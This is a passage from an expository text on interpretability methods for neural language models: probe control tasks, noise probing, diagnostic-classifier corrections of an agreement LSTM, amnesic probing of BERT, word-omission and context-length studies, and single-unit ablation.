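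The results were worse for a more syntactic task, identifying the word that each word depends on in the parse. The control task randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: always choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. A classifier with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control. A simpler classifier scored 89.0% and 82.4%. Hewitt and Liang nevertheless think a hidden layer may sometimes be worthwhile, because the simpler classifier seems to miss some of the information about syntax.

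Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear classifier identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy from ELMo's first layer, 96.6% from its second and 96.3% from an untrained LSTM. The second layer had the highest selectivity, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network, even though its accuracy alone suggests that it gained almost nothing from training. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are harder to identify from the second layer, so the classifier has to rely on something else that the network learned.

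These figures also show a weakness in the measure. The same linear classifier scored 75.7% on the control task with the untrained network, 71.2% with the first layer and 65.2% with the second. Control accuracy therefore depends on the vectors as well as the classifier, and a layer can become more selective just by losing information about which word it represents. For this reason, selectivity is most informative when different classifiers use the same vectors. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that random labels isolate the classifier's contribution. Its own prompt-based method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on parts of speech. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite.

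Control tasks, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents as a baseline for probe accuracy, do not transfer easily to sentence vectors, as Belinkov notes. Whole sentences, unlike words, usually do not reappear in the test set, so if every sentence had its own random label, accuracy on new sentences would be at chance however much the classifier had memorised. Adi and colleagues' control, which removes the sentence vector and keeps the rest of the input, is more useful here.

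Researchers can also design a control around a shortcut they suspect the probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state will work when transplanted. States from early in a chain of reasoning work more often, so a probe could rely on position. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising positions. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the paper's main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they had learned more than position.

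### Adding noise to find the information

Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, tested whether a vector's direction and norm each carry information by destroying them in turn. To destroy the direction, they replaced the vector with a random one and scaled it to the original norm. To destroy the norm, they kept the direction and scaled the vector to a random norm. They trained a new classifier on each version and repeated this 50 times to see whether the differences were larger than chance variation.

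They used Conneau and colleagues' tasks, but they made sentence vectors by averaging word vectors from either GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector, or BERT. The scores below are for GloVe. Each is the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of the right class above a random example of another class, so 0.5 is chance.

| Information left in the vector | Sentence length | Tree depth | Subject number |
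|---|---|---|---|
| Direction and norm | 0.948 | 0.780 | 0.811 |
| Direction only | 0.938 | 0.769 | 0.806 |
| Norm only | 0.548 | 0.514 | 0.500 |
| Neither | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.499 |

The norm alone contains some information about sentence length, as Adi and colleagues' explanation predicts, a very small amount about tree depth, and nothing detectable about subject number. But destroying the norm hardly affects the score for length, so the vector's direction must also contain nearly all of the information about length that the norm does.

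A possible reason is that the mean of real word vectors is not exactly zero. If their mean is μ, the average of a sentence's word vectors is μ plus a random part that shrinks as the sentence grows. The vectors of long sentences therefore point more closely towards μ, and rescaling them does not change their direction. The simple formula for the norm leaves out this effect because it assumes a mean of zero.

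The norm of BERT's vectors contained some information about whether two words had swapped places. The score was 0.556 from the norm alone and 0.938 from the intact vector. So different representations can store different things in the norm, although neither of these is from a recurrent network.

Klubička and Kelleher call their method ablation, but they damage only the classifier's input vectors and then retrain the classifier. The method can therefore show where a property is decodable, but not whether the original model uses it.

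## Reading and correcting number in an agreement LSTM

Giulianelli and colleagues used diagnostic classifiers both to read and to change the internal states of the Gulordava LSTM. They trained the classifiers to find where and when the network stores the subject's number, then used them to adjust its states mid-sentence and test whether this improved verb agreement.

### Where the LSTM stores number

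At every word, each of the LSTM's two layers computes a hidden state, a cell state and the values of three gates, making ten vectors in total. Giulianelli and colleagues trained separate classifiers on each of the ten to predict the number of the main verb. They counted words from the subject so that they could compare states across sentences. In one set of results, the subject is at step 0, an attractor at step 3 and the verb at step 6, as in "the boys near the car over there greet".

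They also separated the sentences in which the LSTM preferred the right verb form from those in which it preferred the wrong one. For the cell state of layer 1, the classifier was 91% accurate on the first group and 65% accurate on the second. Number was harder to decode when the LSTM made a mistake, as expected if the classifier and the LSTM relied on similar information.

The match is far from complete, though. In the second group, the LSTM chose the wrong number every time, so a classifier that read exactly what drove this choice would also have been wrong nearly every time, at least close to the verb. The actual classifier was wrong 35% of the time. The difference between the groups could also arise even if the classifier and the LSTM used entirely different units, because a subject like "sheep", which has the same form in the singular and plural, could cause errors in both.

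*Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) found a larger mismatch in a bidirectional LSTM trained to recover the suffixes of Basque words. Classifiers could largely decode the information needed for the right suffix even when the network predicted a wrong one. These classifiers had two hidden layers, so they may have computed some of the answers themselves. Still, the result illustrates that a network can make errors in using information as well as in storing it.

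### One code or several

Accuracy at each word shows when number is decodable, but not whether the LSTM stores it the same way throughout the sentence. To find out, Giulianelli and colleagues borrowed the temporal generalisation matrix from neuroscience. *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations* (King and Dehaene, 2014) describes the method for recordings of brain activity.

The researcher trains one classifier on the states at step 0, another on the states at step 1, and so on, then tests each classifier on new sentences at every step. If the classifier from step 1 still works at step 4, the network represents number in much the same way at both steps.

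For example, suppose a network stores number in one unit just after the subject and in a second unit for the next two words. At the last step, number is still in the second unit but with its sign reversed, so that the value for plural now means singular. With equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, the matrix of percentage accuracies looks like this:

| | Tested at step 0 | Tested at step 1 | Tested at step 2 | Tested at step 3 |
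|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at step 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Trained at step 1 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Trained at step 2 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Trained at step 3 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Ordinary diagnostic classification gives only the diagonal, which is 100% throughout and shows none of these changes. The square of four 100s in the middle indicates a stable code. Where the accuracy is zero, the information is still present, because a classifier that is always wrong is reading the right unit with its values reversed. King and Dehaene report similar reversals in several brain studies.

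Giulianelli and colleagues found that the LSTM encoded number very differently just after the subject and near the verb. Between these points, it used a relatively stable code, which they call "deep". This stability fits Elman's plots, where the paths for singular and plural subjects stayed apart through three identical words. The early code may differ because the state just after the subject still reflects which noun it was, so a classifier can learn the number of particular nouns. Near the verb, the state has to favour some verb forms over others, which may also change how it encodes number.

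The matrix can exaggerate such changes if it records accuracy. Suppose one unit has a value of −1 for singular and +1 for plural at an early step, then 2 for singular and 4 for plural at a later one. A classifier trained at the early step to split the values at 0 will label every later state plural and score 50%, although the unit still separates singular from plural perfectly and in the same direction. For this reason, King and Dehaene recommend a measure of how well a classifier ranks examples of one class above those of the other. Giulianelli and colleagues reported accuracies, so some of the apparent change between steps could be a shift in the average state.

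In sentences where the LSTM went on to prefer the wrong verb, it seemed to store the subject's number wrongly from the beginning, long before the verb. An attractor cannot cause an error that precedes it, but it could still overwrite a representation that was already weak. The early errors also suggested where to intervene.

### Correcting the state after the subject

Giulianelli and colleagues paused the LSTM just after the subject and gave its hidden state and cell state to the trained classifiers. They compared the classifiers' predictions with the correct number, moved both vectors slightly in the direction that reduced the error, and let the LSTM continue with the rest of the sentence.

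For a linear classifier with a logistic output, the calculation is short. If h is the hidden state, the classifier's probability that the verb is plural is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

where w holds the classifier's weights and b is a constant. Let y be 1 if the right answer is plural and 0 if it is singular. The gradient of the usual error measure with respect to h is (p − y) w, so the corrected state is

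h' = h − η (p − y) w

where η sets the size of the step. Giulianelli and colleagues settled on 0.5 by trying different values. Suppose the right answer is plural, w · h + b is −0.4 and the squared length of w is 4. The classifier then gives plural a probability of 0.40. The correction adds 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30 times w to the state, which raises w · h + b to about 0.8 and the probability to 0.69. The further the classifier is from the right answer, the larger the correction. The LSTM's own weights stay the same.

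One of the test sentences begins "An official estimate issued in 2003". Without the correction, the LSTM gave the wrong verb form, "suggest", a slightly higher log probability (−5.70) than the right form, "suggests" (−5.75). With the correction, these became −6.44 and −5.69. If the logarithms are natural, "suggest" was originally about 6% more probable than "suggests", and "suggests" ended up about twice as probable as "suggest". Almost all of the change came from "suggest", whose probability halved, while the probability of "suggests" rose by only 6%. The log probabilities of "in" and "2003" changed by less than 0.03.

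The correction raised accuracy on the agreement test from 78.1% to 85.4% for the original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% for the nonce sentences. It made little difference to how well the LSTM predicted words in a small sample of ordinary text, so it had not damaged the network in general.

The correction also made number easier for the classifiers to decode through the following words, and in places the improvement grew. An improvement was bound to appear at the step where the researchers applied the correction, since they had adjusted the state for that purpose. But it also appeared in the gates, which they had not adjusted. The LSTM had therefore carried the change forward, and it had affected later calculations.

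### Steering and relying

Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that their classifiers had found features the LSTM uses, rather than patterns that happen to match the labels. The experiment partly supports this, but the correction includes the right answer, which the LSTM does not have when it runs unaided.

Another hypothetical two-unit network stores the subject's number in its second unit, but only its first unit affects the choice of verb. A classifier trained on both units gives the second a weight of 1. It gives the first a weight of 0.2 because the two units are loosely correlated in the training sentences. Nearly all of the classifier's accuracy therefore comes from a unit that has no effect on the verb. Each correction still moves the first unit slightly towards the right answer, because the researcher has supplied that answer. If the network gave the two verb forms nearly equal probabilities,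 as in "An official estimate", this small shift can change the verb.

The gain shows that moving the state along the classifier's direction can steer the LSTM's output, but not that the LSTM normally relies on the information the classifier decodes. The result would be surprising if the direction had nothing to do with agreement. A random direction in a space of 650 dimensions typically has only about 4% of its length along any given direction, so a random push of the same size would usually have little effect on the verb. Testing random pushes would strengthen the evidence that the direction is related to agreement, as would pushing the state towards the wrong answer to see whether accuracy falls.

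The correction reduced the number of errors from nine to six on the 41 original sentences, and from 108 to 90 on the 369 nonce sentences. Three sentences are too few to support much by themselves. The difference of 18 is better evidence, but the nonce sentences are variants of the same 41 originals. The number of remaining errors is more striking, since the researchers had effectively used the right answer to adjust the LSTM's state. The step may have been too small, later words may have undone the correction, or the classifier's direction may only partly match the one that affects the choice of verb.

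The method also has limited use for improving a language model, because it needs the correct answer and new text has no labels. The classifier's own prediction could replace the label. This might still help if the classifier can recover number in some of the sentences that the LSTM gets wrong, as the 65% figure suggests. It would also be a fairer test of whether the LSTM stores information that it fails to use.

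### Removing what a classifier finds

Another approach, which does not require telling the network the answer, is to remove the information and measure how much worse the network performs. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, reason that if a model uses a property for a task, removing that property should make it worse at the task. They tested this on BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words.

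Their procedure begins with a linear classifier for the property. For a property with two values and a classifier with weights w, they remove the direction w from every vector h:

h' = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

Now w · h' is always 0, so the classifier gives the same answer for every word. A new classifier may still be able to predict the property from another direction, so the researchers train one, remove its direction too, and repeat until a classifier is barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

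Removing directions can harm a model whatever information they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows BERT's percentage accuracy before and after removal when its input included the word it had to predict.

| Property | Classifier accuracy before | Word prediction before | After random removal | After targeted removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
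| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The coarse parts of speech are the clearest example of information that BERT used. Removing them lowered its score by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions. Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but removing them did no harm. The classifier's accuracy therefore did not show how much BERT depended on a property at this stage. Elazar and colleagues also report no correlation between accuracy and dependence across the six properties, although a correlation would have been hard to detect with so few.

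Grammatical relations, such as subject and object, are a less convincing case. The procedure removed 738 directions from vectors with 768 coordinates, which can have left little of each vector, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. When BERT had to predict a hidden word instead, random and targeted removal both reduced accuracy to 4.7%. By the researchers' own criterion, this result is not evidence that BERT used information about grammatical relations.

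Hiding the word also changed the result for phrase boundaries. With the word hidden, removing them lowered accuracy by 0.8 points for the start of a phrase and 1.5 for the end, while random removal lowered it by less than half a point. These losses are small, but predicting a hidden word is closer to what BERT learned to do than predicting a visible one, which is mostly copying.

Removing part-of-speech information reduced accuracy much more for some word classes than for others. With the word hidden, accuracy fell from 78.0 to 4.3% on conjunctions and from 82.3 to 16.6% on determiners such as "the", but only from 42.9 to 34.3% on nouns. In the sentences the researchers inspected, "and" became "rotate" and "of" became "say". There are few conjunctions, so knowing that the next word is a conjunction nearly determines the word, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands of possibilities.

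A harmless removal does not prove that the model never used the property. Most of these tests removed the property after the last layer, but BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When Elazar and colleagues removed phrase boundaries from middle layers with the word hidden, the effect was larger than at other layers but still small. The method also leaves behind anything that only a non-linear classifier could find. A harmful removal is also ambiguous, because the deleted directions may carry other properties that tend to occur with the one being tested.

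Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, offer a closer comparison with the LSTM experiment than Elazar and colleagues, who did not test grammatical number and measured the prediction of any word rather than the choice between two verb forms. Lasri and colleagues looked for an encoding of number whose removal would harm BERT on the number-agreement task, and found that BERT relied on a linear one. BERT had separate encodings for nouns and verbs, and they identified the layers in which number passed from a noun to its verb. The LSTM's code for number similarly changes between the subject and the verb, but over time rather than across layers.

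Agreement can also depend on directions that make up very little of the hidden state. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) removed eight directions from the hidden states of a language model early in its training. They accounted for at most 1% of the hidden state's length, but accuracy on subject-verb agreement fell from 78.1% to 50.0%. The paper did not use a diagnostic classifier to choose these directions, so the result shows what removal can detect but does not show that classifiers find the right directions.

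### Brackets and attention

Natural language makes it hard to know which properties a network needs. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, avoided this problem by training small networks on sequences of nested brackets. In "( [ { } ] )", each closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket that is still open. They could therefore calculate the depth of nesting at every position, the distance between two brackets in the tree of nested pairs, and which bracket was due to close next.

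Their networks were two-layer transformers, not recurrent networks. In each layer, an attention head computes how much information each position takes from every earlier position. The main networks chose the right closing bracket 98.2 to 100% of the time when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back.

Probes could decode depth and distance from the networks' internal vectors. On the harder versions of the task, removing the depth directions did not affect accuracy. For distance, removing the eight directions most closely aligned with the probe lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while removing eight random directions lowered it by 48.5. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy by about 97 points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by about 1. Sharma and colleagues concluded that attention to the matching bracket was causally necessary,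 but that depth and distance were not, even though they could be decoded.

The evidence for depth is more convincing than the evidence for distance. In the main network, the correlation between predicted and actual distance was only 0.35, and the predictions had larger errors than guessing the average distance every time. For depth, the correlation was 0.67, and the probes did better still on the harder tasks. But a network can choose the right closing bracket without knowing the depth, because the choice depends only on the type of the last open bracket. Depth would matter more for predicting whether the next bracket opens or closes.

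Another test in the same paper weakens the conclusion. Attention compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier one. When Sharma and colleagues removed the directions found by the probe from the queries and keys, the share of attention going to the matching bracket fell by 78 to 89 percentage points. They take this to mean that attention probably does use the decodable information. The earlier removals could have missed this because the probes read the output of the final layer, and the network has already found the matching bracket by then. Removing random directions did a lot of damage elsewhere, so it is hard to say how specific the new effect is without also removing random directions from the queries and keys.

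Sharma and colleagues also trained four small transformers on template sentences with one subject and up to three nouns between it and the verb. A probe decoded the subject's number with at least 99% accuracy. Blocking attention from the verb's position to the subject in the second layer reduced three of the networks to chance accuracy, and the fourth failed when the researchers blocked it in both layers. They count this as another case of information that is decodable but not necessary. However, the subject's number must reach the output in some form for the verb to agree with it, and they report only probe scores and attention tests for number, with no test that removes it from the internal vectors.

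The importance of a single attention connection may not carry over to models trained on ordinary text. Timkey (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, studied attention heads that link verbs to their subjects and forced them to attend to a different noun. The model's predictions still agreed more with the subject than with that noun. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found that how well probes recovered syntactic structure from a model did not predict how well that model handled subject-verb agreement. But in an earlier study by Lovering and colleagues, cited by Belinkov, models were more likely to make predictions consistent with a property when that property was easier to extract.

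The LSTM has no attention, so any information about the subject has to pass through its states. Giulianelli and colleagues' classifiers found directions that predict number, but whether the LSTM uses those directions remains open. Testing this by removal would require deleting number from the hidden and cell states of both layers, because a copy left in any of them could restore it in the others. Each step would also need its own classifiers, because the LSTM's encoding of number changes during the sentence. Lakretz and colleagues used a simpler intervention, silencing individual units, including the two they call 776 and 988.

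## Removing words from the input

Researchers can also leave the network intact and delete words from its input. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) treats deleting words and silencing units as versions of one method, but the first tests whether the network's behaviour depends on a given word and the second tests this for a given unit. For example, the toy network chooses its verb by the most recent noun. Deleting "cabinet" from "The keys to the cabinet" switches its verb from singular to plural, and deleting "keys" changes nothing. The network therefore relies on the wrong noun, but the deletions do not reveal which unit carries that noun's number.

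### Omission scores

Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2017), in *Representation of Linguistic Form and Function in Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied a network called Imaginet, which learns from captions of photographs. It has two GRU pathways that share one set of word vectors. The visual pathway reads a whole caption and then predicts the features that an image-recognition network computed from the photograph. The textual pathway predicts the next word at every step. Both learn from the same captions, so differences between them should come mostly from their tasks. For comparison, the researchers also trained a separate GRU language model without images, and a model that predicts the image from the sum of the word vectors and so cannot use word order.

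To measure how much a word matters, they ran each caption through the network with and without it and compared the final hidden states:

omission(i, S) = 1 − cos(h_end(S), h_end(S\i))

The omission score of the i-th word in a sentence S is 1 − cos(h_end(S), h_end(S\i)), where S\i is the sentence without that word and h_end is the hidden state after the end-of-sentence symbol. Suppose a network with two units ends "the black dog is running" in the state (0.6, 0.8). Without "black" it ends in (0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have length 1, so the cosine is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and the omission score of "black" is 0.04. If the state without "dog" is (0.9, 0), the cosine is 0.54 / 0.9 = 0.6, and the omission score of "dog" is 0.4.

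In "a baby sits on a bed laughing with a laptop computer open", the visual pathway had high scores for "baby" and "bed" and a lower one for "laptop". When the researchers used the pathway's predictions to search for the best-matching photograph, the full caption retrieved one of a baby on a bed with a laptop, and the caption without "baby" retrieved one of a man on a bed.

Across all captions, the visual pathway's scores were high for nouns, lower for adjectives, lower still for verbs, and low for most function words such as "the" and "of". The textual pathway's scores were more even, and it was more sensitive than the visual pathway to determiners, pronouns, prepositions and finite verbs. Kádár and colleagues found the same contrast when they grouped words by grammatical function, using labels from an automatic parser. Subjects, direct objects and adjectives modifying a noun mattered relatively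 more to the visual pathway, and determiners, auxiliaries, possessives and conjunctions to the textual one. The separate language model resembled the textual pathway, but its scores were higher overall.

A pathway could produce this pattern by giving each word a fixed weight, high for "dog" and low for "the", whatever its role in the sentence. To test whether the pathways do more than this, the researchers fitted linear regressions that predict a word's omission score from the word itself, its position and its grammatical function. The table gives the proportion of variance each regression explained on words not used to fit it.

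| Model | Word | Word and position | Word and function | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 0.654 | 0.661 | 0.670 | 0.670 |
| Separate language model | 0.358 | 0.586 | 0.415 | 0.601 |
| Textual pathway | 0.364 | 0.703 | 0.451 | 0.715 |
| Visual pathway | 0.490 | 0.506 | 0.515 | 0.523 |

For the visual pathway, grammatical function explained slightly more than position did, by a margin of 0.009, which Kádár and colleagues take as a hint that syntactic structure matters beyond word order. This is hard to accept because the margin was the same for the sum model, which has no access to grammatical function. Adding function to a regression that already included the word and its position improved the fit by 0.017 for the visual pathway and 0.009 for the sum model. Kádár and colleagues attribute the sum model's gain to words that were missing from the data used to fit the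 regressions, and the same cause could account for about half of the visual pathway's gain.

Individual words give somewhat better evidence. "Baby", "dog", "zebra" and several other nouns had high scores in the visual pathway when they were subjects and low scores when they came second in a pair, as in "A cow and its baby eating grass". But a sum of word vectors might behave similarly. If "cow" and "baby" have similar vectors, removing one of them barely changes the direction of the sum. Kádár and colleagues show these scores only for the visual pathway, so we cannot check this explanation.

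Position affected the scores much more in the two language models, where words near the end of the caption scored higher, partly because the measurement was taken at the end. The visual pathway gave extra weight to the first words, which makes sense because captions tend to begin with the main object, as in "two zebras are grazing in tall grass".

### From states to choices of verb

The omission score measures how much the state changes, but the state can change without affecting the network's behaviour. In the toy network, the phrase "The keys to the cabinet" produces the state (−1, +1). Deleting "keys" gives (−1, −1), and deleting "cabinet" gives (+1, +1). Both have a cosine of 0 with the original state, so both words score 1, although only "cabinet" affects the verb. A language model also has the timing problem that affects sentence vectors, because the final state may no longer reflect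 a word that determined the verb earlier.

In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) avoided both problems by measuring the output. They trained networks on the data of Linzen and colleagues to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. They then deleted words from each sentence one at a time and found the word whose deletion most reduced the network's score for its original prediction. In sentences that the network got right, this word was the subject 79% of the time for an LSTM and 81% for a GRU. Always picking the word just before the verb would have found the subject about 66% of the time.

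When Poerner and colleagues replaced the word's vector with zeros, leaving a gap in the sentence, the figures rose to 86% and 91%. They suspect deletion does worse because it disturbs the syntax of the rest of the sentence. Even a perfect method would not reach 100%, because other words can indicate number too. In "few if any events in history are", for example, "few" is a good clue that the verb is plural.

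These results bear more directly on syntax than the caption scores do, but they combine sentences with and without attractors, so they are weaker evidence than results for attractor sentences alone would be.

### Top-k contexts

In the 2016 version of their paper, Kádár and colleagues also introduced top-k contexts, a way to study single units without removing anything. The researcher runs a set of sentences through the network and records every unit's value after every word. For each unit, the researcher then sorts the words by that value and reads the k highest, along with the few words before each.

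One unit in the visual pathway had its highest values after phrases about electronics, such as "and a laptop" and "camera parts and". A unit in the textual pathway responded to both meaning and grammar. Its highest values came after phrases such as "other cars driving" and "watches cars racing", in which a verb of motion follows a vehicle. Another was highest after "dog sticking his" and "is brushing her", which end in possessives.

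Some units seemed to carry information forward from earlier words. One unit in the textual pathway helped to predict which words were objects of prepositions. The contexts that activated it most included "in a baseball", "around a dirt" and "on a grass", so its activation was highest two words after the preposition rather than at the preposition. But these phrases all concern the outdoors, so grammar alone does not explain the unit's activation.

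Reading the top contexts is quicker than inspecting plots of whole sentences, but it reveals only one end of a unit's range. If a unit is at +0.9 after singular subjects and −0.9 after plural ones, every top context will be singular, and the list won't show that the unit also encodes plurals. The published version replaced the method with mutual information, which measures how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about a unit's value, whether that value is high or low. Kádár and colleagues calculated this for sequences of words and for sequences of grammatical labels. Units in the textual pathway were more closely associated with the grammatical labels than units in the visual pathway were, though this is still only a correlation.

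### How much context an LSTM uses

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, altered much longer stretches of text. They trained three-layer LSTM language models on newspaper (Penn Treebank) and Wikipedia (WikiText-2) articles. They then changed the preceding text at test time and measured how much worse the models predicted the next token (a word or punctuation mark).

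They report their results as perplexity. A model's loss on a word is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that word, and perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 60 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 60 equally likely words. The unaltered models had perplexities of about 59 on the newspaper text and 67 on Wikipedia.

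The simplest change was truncation, which meant giving the model only the most recent n tokens. Perplexity came within about 1% of its normal value once n reached 150 for the newspaper text and 250 for Wikipedia. Khandelwal and colleagues summarise this as an effective context of about 200 tokens, or eight to ten sentences. This length barely changed with the size of the network or other training settings, but it did vary with the word being predicted. The model needed only the last 50 tokens for common words and the last ten for determiners, but more than 200 for rare words.

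Khandelwal and colleagues next shuffled the words within a 20-token window. This raised the loss a lot when the window covered the nearest 20 tokens and very little when it was further away. Shuffling or reversing all the words beyond a given distance had no effect once that distance reached 50 tokens. Replacing those distant words with a random passage still raised the loss, so the LSTM was using the words themselves, though not their order. They infer that the LSTM retains only the rough topic of distant text.

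To compare kinds of words, one experiment deleted words from a 300-token context but kept the nearest five tokens. Deleting all the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) raised perplexity on the newspaper text by about 65%, while deleting the same number of words at random raised it by only 17%. Deleting all the other words, which the study classes as function words, raised it by about 15%, roughly the same as deleting that many at random. When the experiment kept the nearest 20 tokens, only the deletion of content words had much effect.

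Deleting words at random did surprisingly little harm. Slightly more than half of the words are content words, so random deletion removes about half of each kind. If every word contributed independently, the harm should have been around 40%, midway between 65% and 15%. Content words must therefore partly substitute for one another. One would expect this if the network uses them to work out the topic, because a few words about interest rates convey the topic almost as well as many.

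Another test measured how well the LSTM predicted words that had already occurred in the context. When the next word had appeared within the last 50 tokens, deleting its earlier occurrences raised perplexity by almost 9%, while deleting everything beyond 50 tokens raised it by about 3.5%. When the word had appeared only further back, deleting its earlier occurrences raised perplexity by 2%, while deleting everything beyond 50 tokens raised it by 12%. The LSTM seems to have copied recent words but predicted distant ones from the topic.

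Deletion might have done harm by making the text ungrammatical, so the researchers tried replacing the earlier occurrences instead, in one version with another word of the same part of speech and similar frequency. Replacement did more harm to the recent words than deletion, up to 14%, apparently because the new word misled the model. The size of an ablation effect therefore depends on what replaces the missing part, which is also true when ablating a unit.

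### What averages hide about syntax

Word order mattered within the last sentence, and the function words that hold a sentence together had some effect there. These findings don't establish that the LSTM used syntax only within that sentence. Shuffling 20 tokens also separates words that often occur together, such as "New" and "York", so a model that had learned only common phrases would do worse too.

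The lack of an effect at longer distances doesn't rule out the use of syntax there either, because perplexity averages over every word. Suppose one word in 200 is a verb whose number depends on the order of words more than 20 tokens back, and that shuffling those words halves the probability of the right form. The average loss rises by ln 2 / 200, or about 0.0035, so perplexity rises by about 0.35%. Khandelwal and colleagues counted differences of 1 to 2% as similar performance when they measured the effective context, so an effect of this size would go unnoticed even if the network had lost all ability to choose the right number for these verbs.

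Deleting or shuffling words can thus show which words and orderings affect prediction, but not how the network stores them. Like accuracy, these methods cannot show whether the network has grasped the sentence's structure or is just carrying forward the first noun's grammatical number.

### Unfamiliar text

A more general objection is that networks are not trained on text with half its words missing. When a network's predictions get worse, it may have lost information it needed, or it may be reacting badly to unfamiliar input. *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?* (2021) argues that a neural model's behaviour on familiar kinds of text gives little insight into its behaviour in novel contexts. If so, it is also risky to infer how a network processes ordinary text from how it responds when words are removed.

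Khandelwal and colleagues reply that the mismatch is unavoidable because they wanted to study an LSTM trained in the ordinary way. They describe their measured losses as upper bounds, which would probably be lower if the model had also trained on altered text. Their LSTM's perplexity rose by 25% when its context was cut to 13 tokens, whereas an LSTM that Chelba and colleagues had trained with 13 tokens of context was only 8% worse than one with unlimited context. On these figures, unfamiliarity with short contexts could account for about two-thirds of the increase, although the two studies also trained their models differently in other ways.

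The reply is more convincing for harmless changes than for harmful ones. If scrambling distant words does no harm even though the input is strange, the network's average performance does not depend on their order. The 65% loss from deleting content words is especially hard to interpret, because the deletion leaves a string such as "of the in a to", which is much less like English than text with random words missing. This difference may explain part of the gap between 65% and 17%.

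O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, separated the two explanations by training a new model for each alteration. Their models were transformers, and they altered a block of 512 tokens before the text to be predicted. They measured

information removed = (L_altered − L_full) / (L_none − L_full)

where L is the loss with the altered block, the full block or no block. A value of 0 means that the alteration removed nothing useful, and 1 means that the model might as well not have had the block at all.

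Deleting everything except nouns from the block removed only 20% of the information useful for predicting the next 256 tokens, and keeping verbs as well reduced the loss to 13%. Much more was lost when O'Connor and Andreas made the deletions only at test time, as Khandelwal and colleagues had done. So a model can do well with nouns and verbs alone if it was trained on text in that form.

Shuffling all the words in the block removed 41% of the useful information over the same stretch and 84% over the next 256 tokens. These are shares of a small benefit, since extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%, so they conflict less than they seem to with the finding that order has no effect beyond 50 tokens. Direct access to earlier words may also help transformers use their order.

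Retraining removes the objection, but it shows what a model of this kind can learn to extract from altered text, not what an existing model uses when it reads normal text. For an existing model, the practical remedy is to make alterations that differ in as few respects as possible. *Learning from Context* (2026), which applies both truncation and shuffling to GPT-2, notes that truncation can affect predictions just by changing where the text begins. Shuffling controls for this by keeping the length the same.

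### Linking words to units

Changing the input can also help locate information if the researcher records the internal states. Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, did this with the Gulordava LSTM. They took 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina*, each with two parts joined by ", and". They replaced the first part with other passages from the novel, kept the second part, and recorded how long each unit in the second layer continued to differ from its normal value. Because the passages were real text, the input was less strange than scrambled words, although the two parts no longer belonged together.

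For about 70% of the 635 measurable units, the difference halved within three words. Only about 13% took longer than seven. Units 776 and 988 took about three words, which seems short for units involved in long-distance agreement. However, a clause has often just ended before ", and", so there may have been no later verb that needed the earlier subject's number. When the first part ended with a full stop instead, most units retained very little of it.

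Chien and colleagues also shuffled the original first part instead of replacing it. The presence of particular words explained much of what the units retained. But several units retained context for longer when it was coherent language, so their values depended on word order as well as the words themselves.

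## Removing single units from the agreement LSTM

Lakretz and colleagues silenced the Gulordava LSTM's 1,300 units one at a time to find which ones it needs for agreement, and two mattered much more than the rest. To explain what these two units do and what controls them, they plotted the units' gates, trained classifiers on the rest of the network and examined the weights between units.

### Seven kinds of sentence

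The effects of removing a unit can cancel out over a mixed set of sentences, so the researchers wrote seven templates to test each construction separately.

| Template | Example |
|---|---|
| Simple | the boy greets the guy |
| Adverb | the boy probably greets the guy |
| Two adverbs | the boy most probably greets the guy |
| Joined adverbs | the boy openly and deliberately greets the guy |
| Name | the boy near Pat greets the guy |
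| Noun | the boy near the car greets the guy |
| Noun and adverb | the boy near the car kindly greets the guy |

They filled the templates from small pools of words, including 20 nouns for subjects and objects and 15 verbs, chosen so that no combination would sound odd. They varied the grammatical number of the subject and of any common noun before the verb, which gave 18 sets of 600 sentences. They also used a set of natural sentences from Linzen and colleagues.

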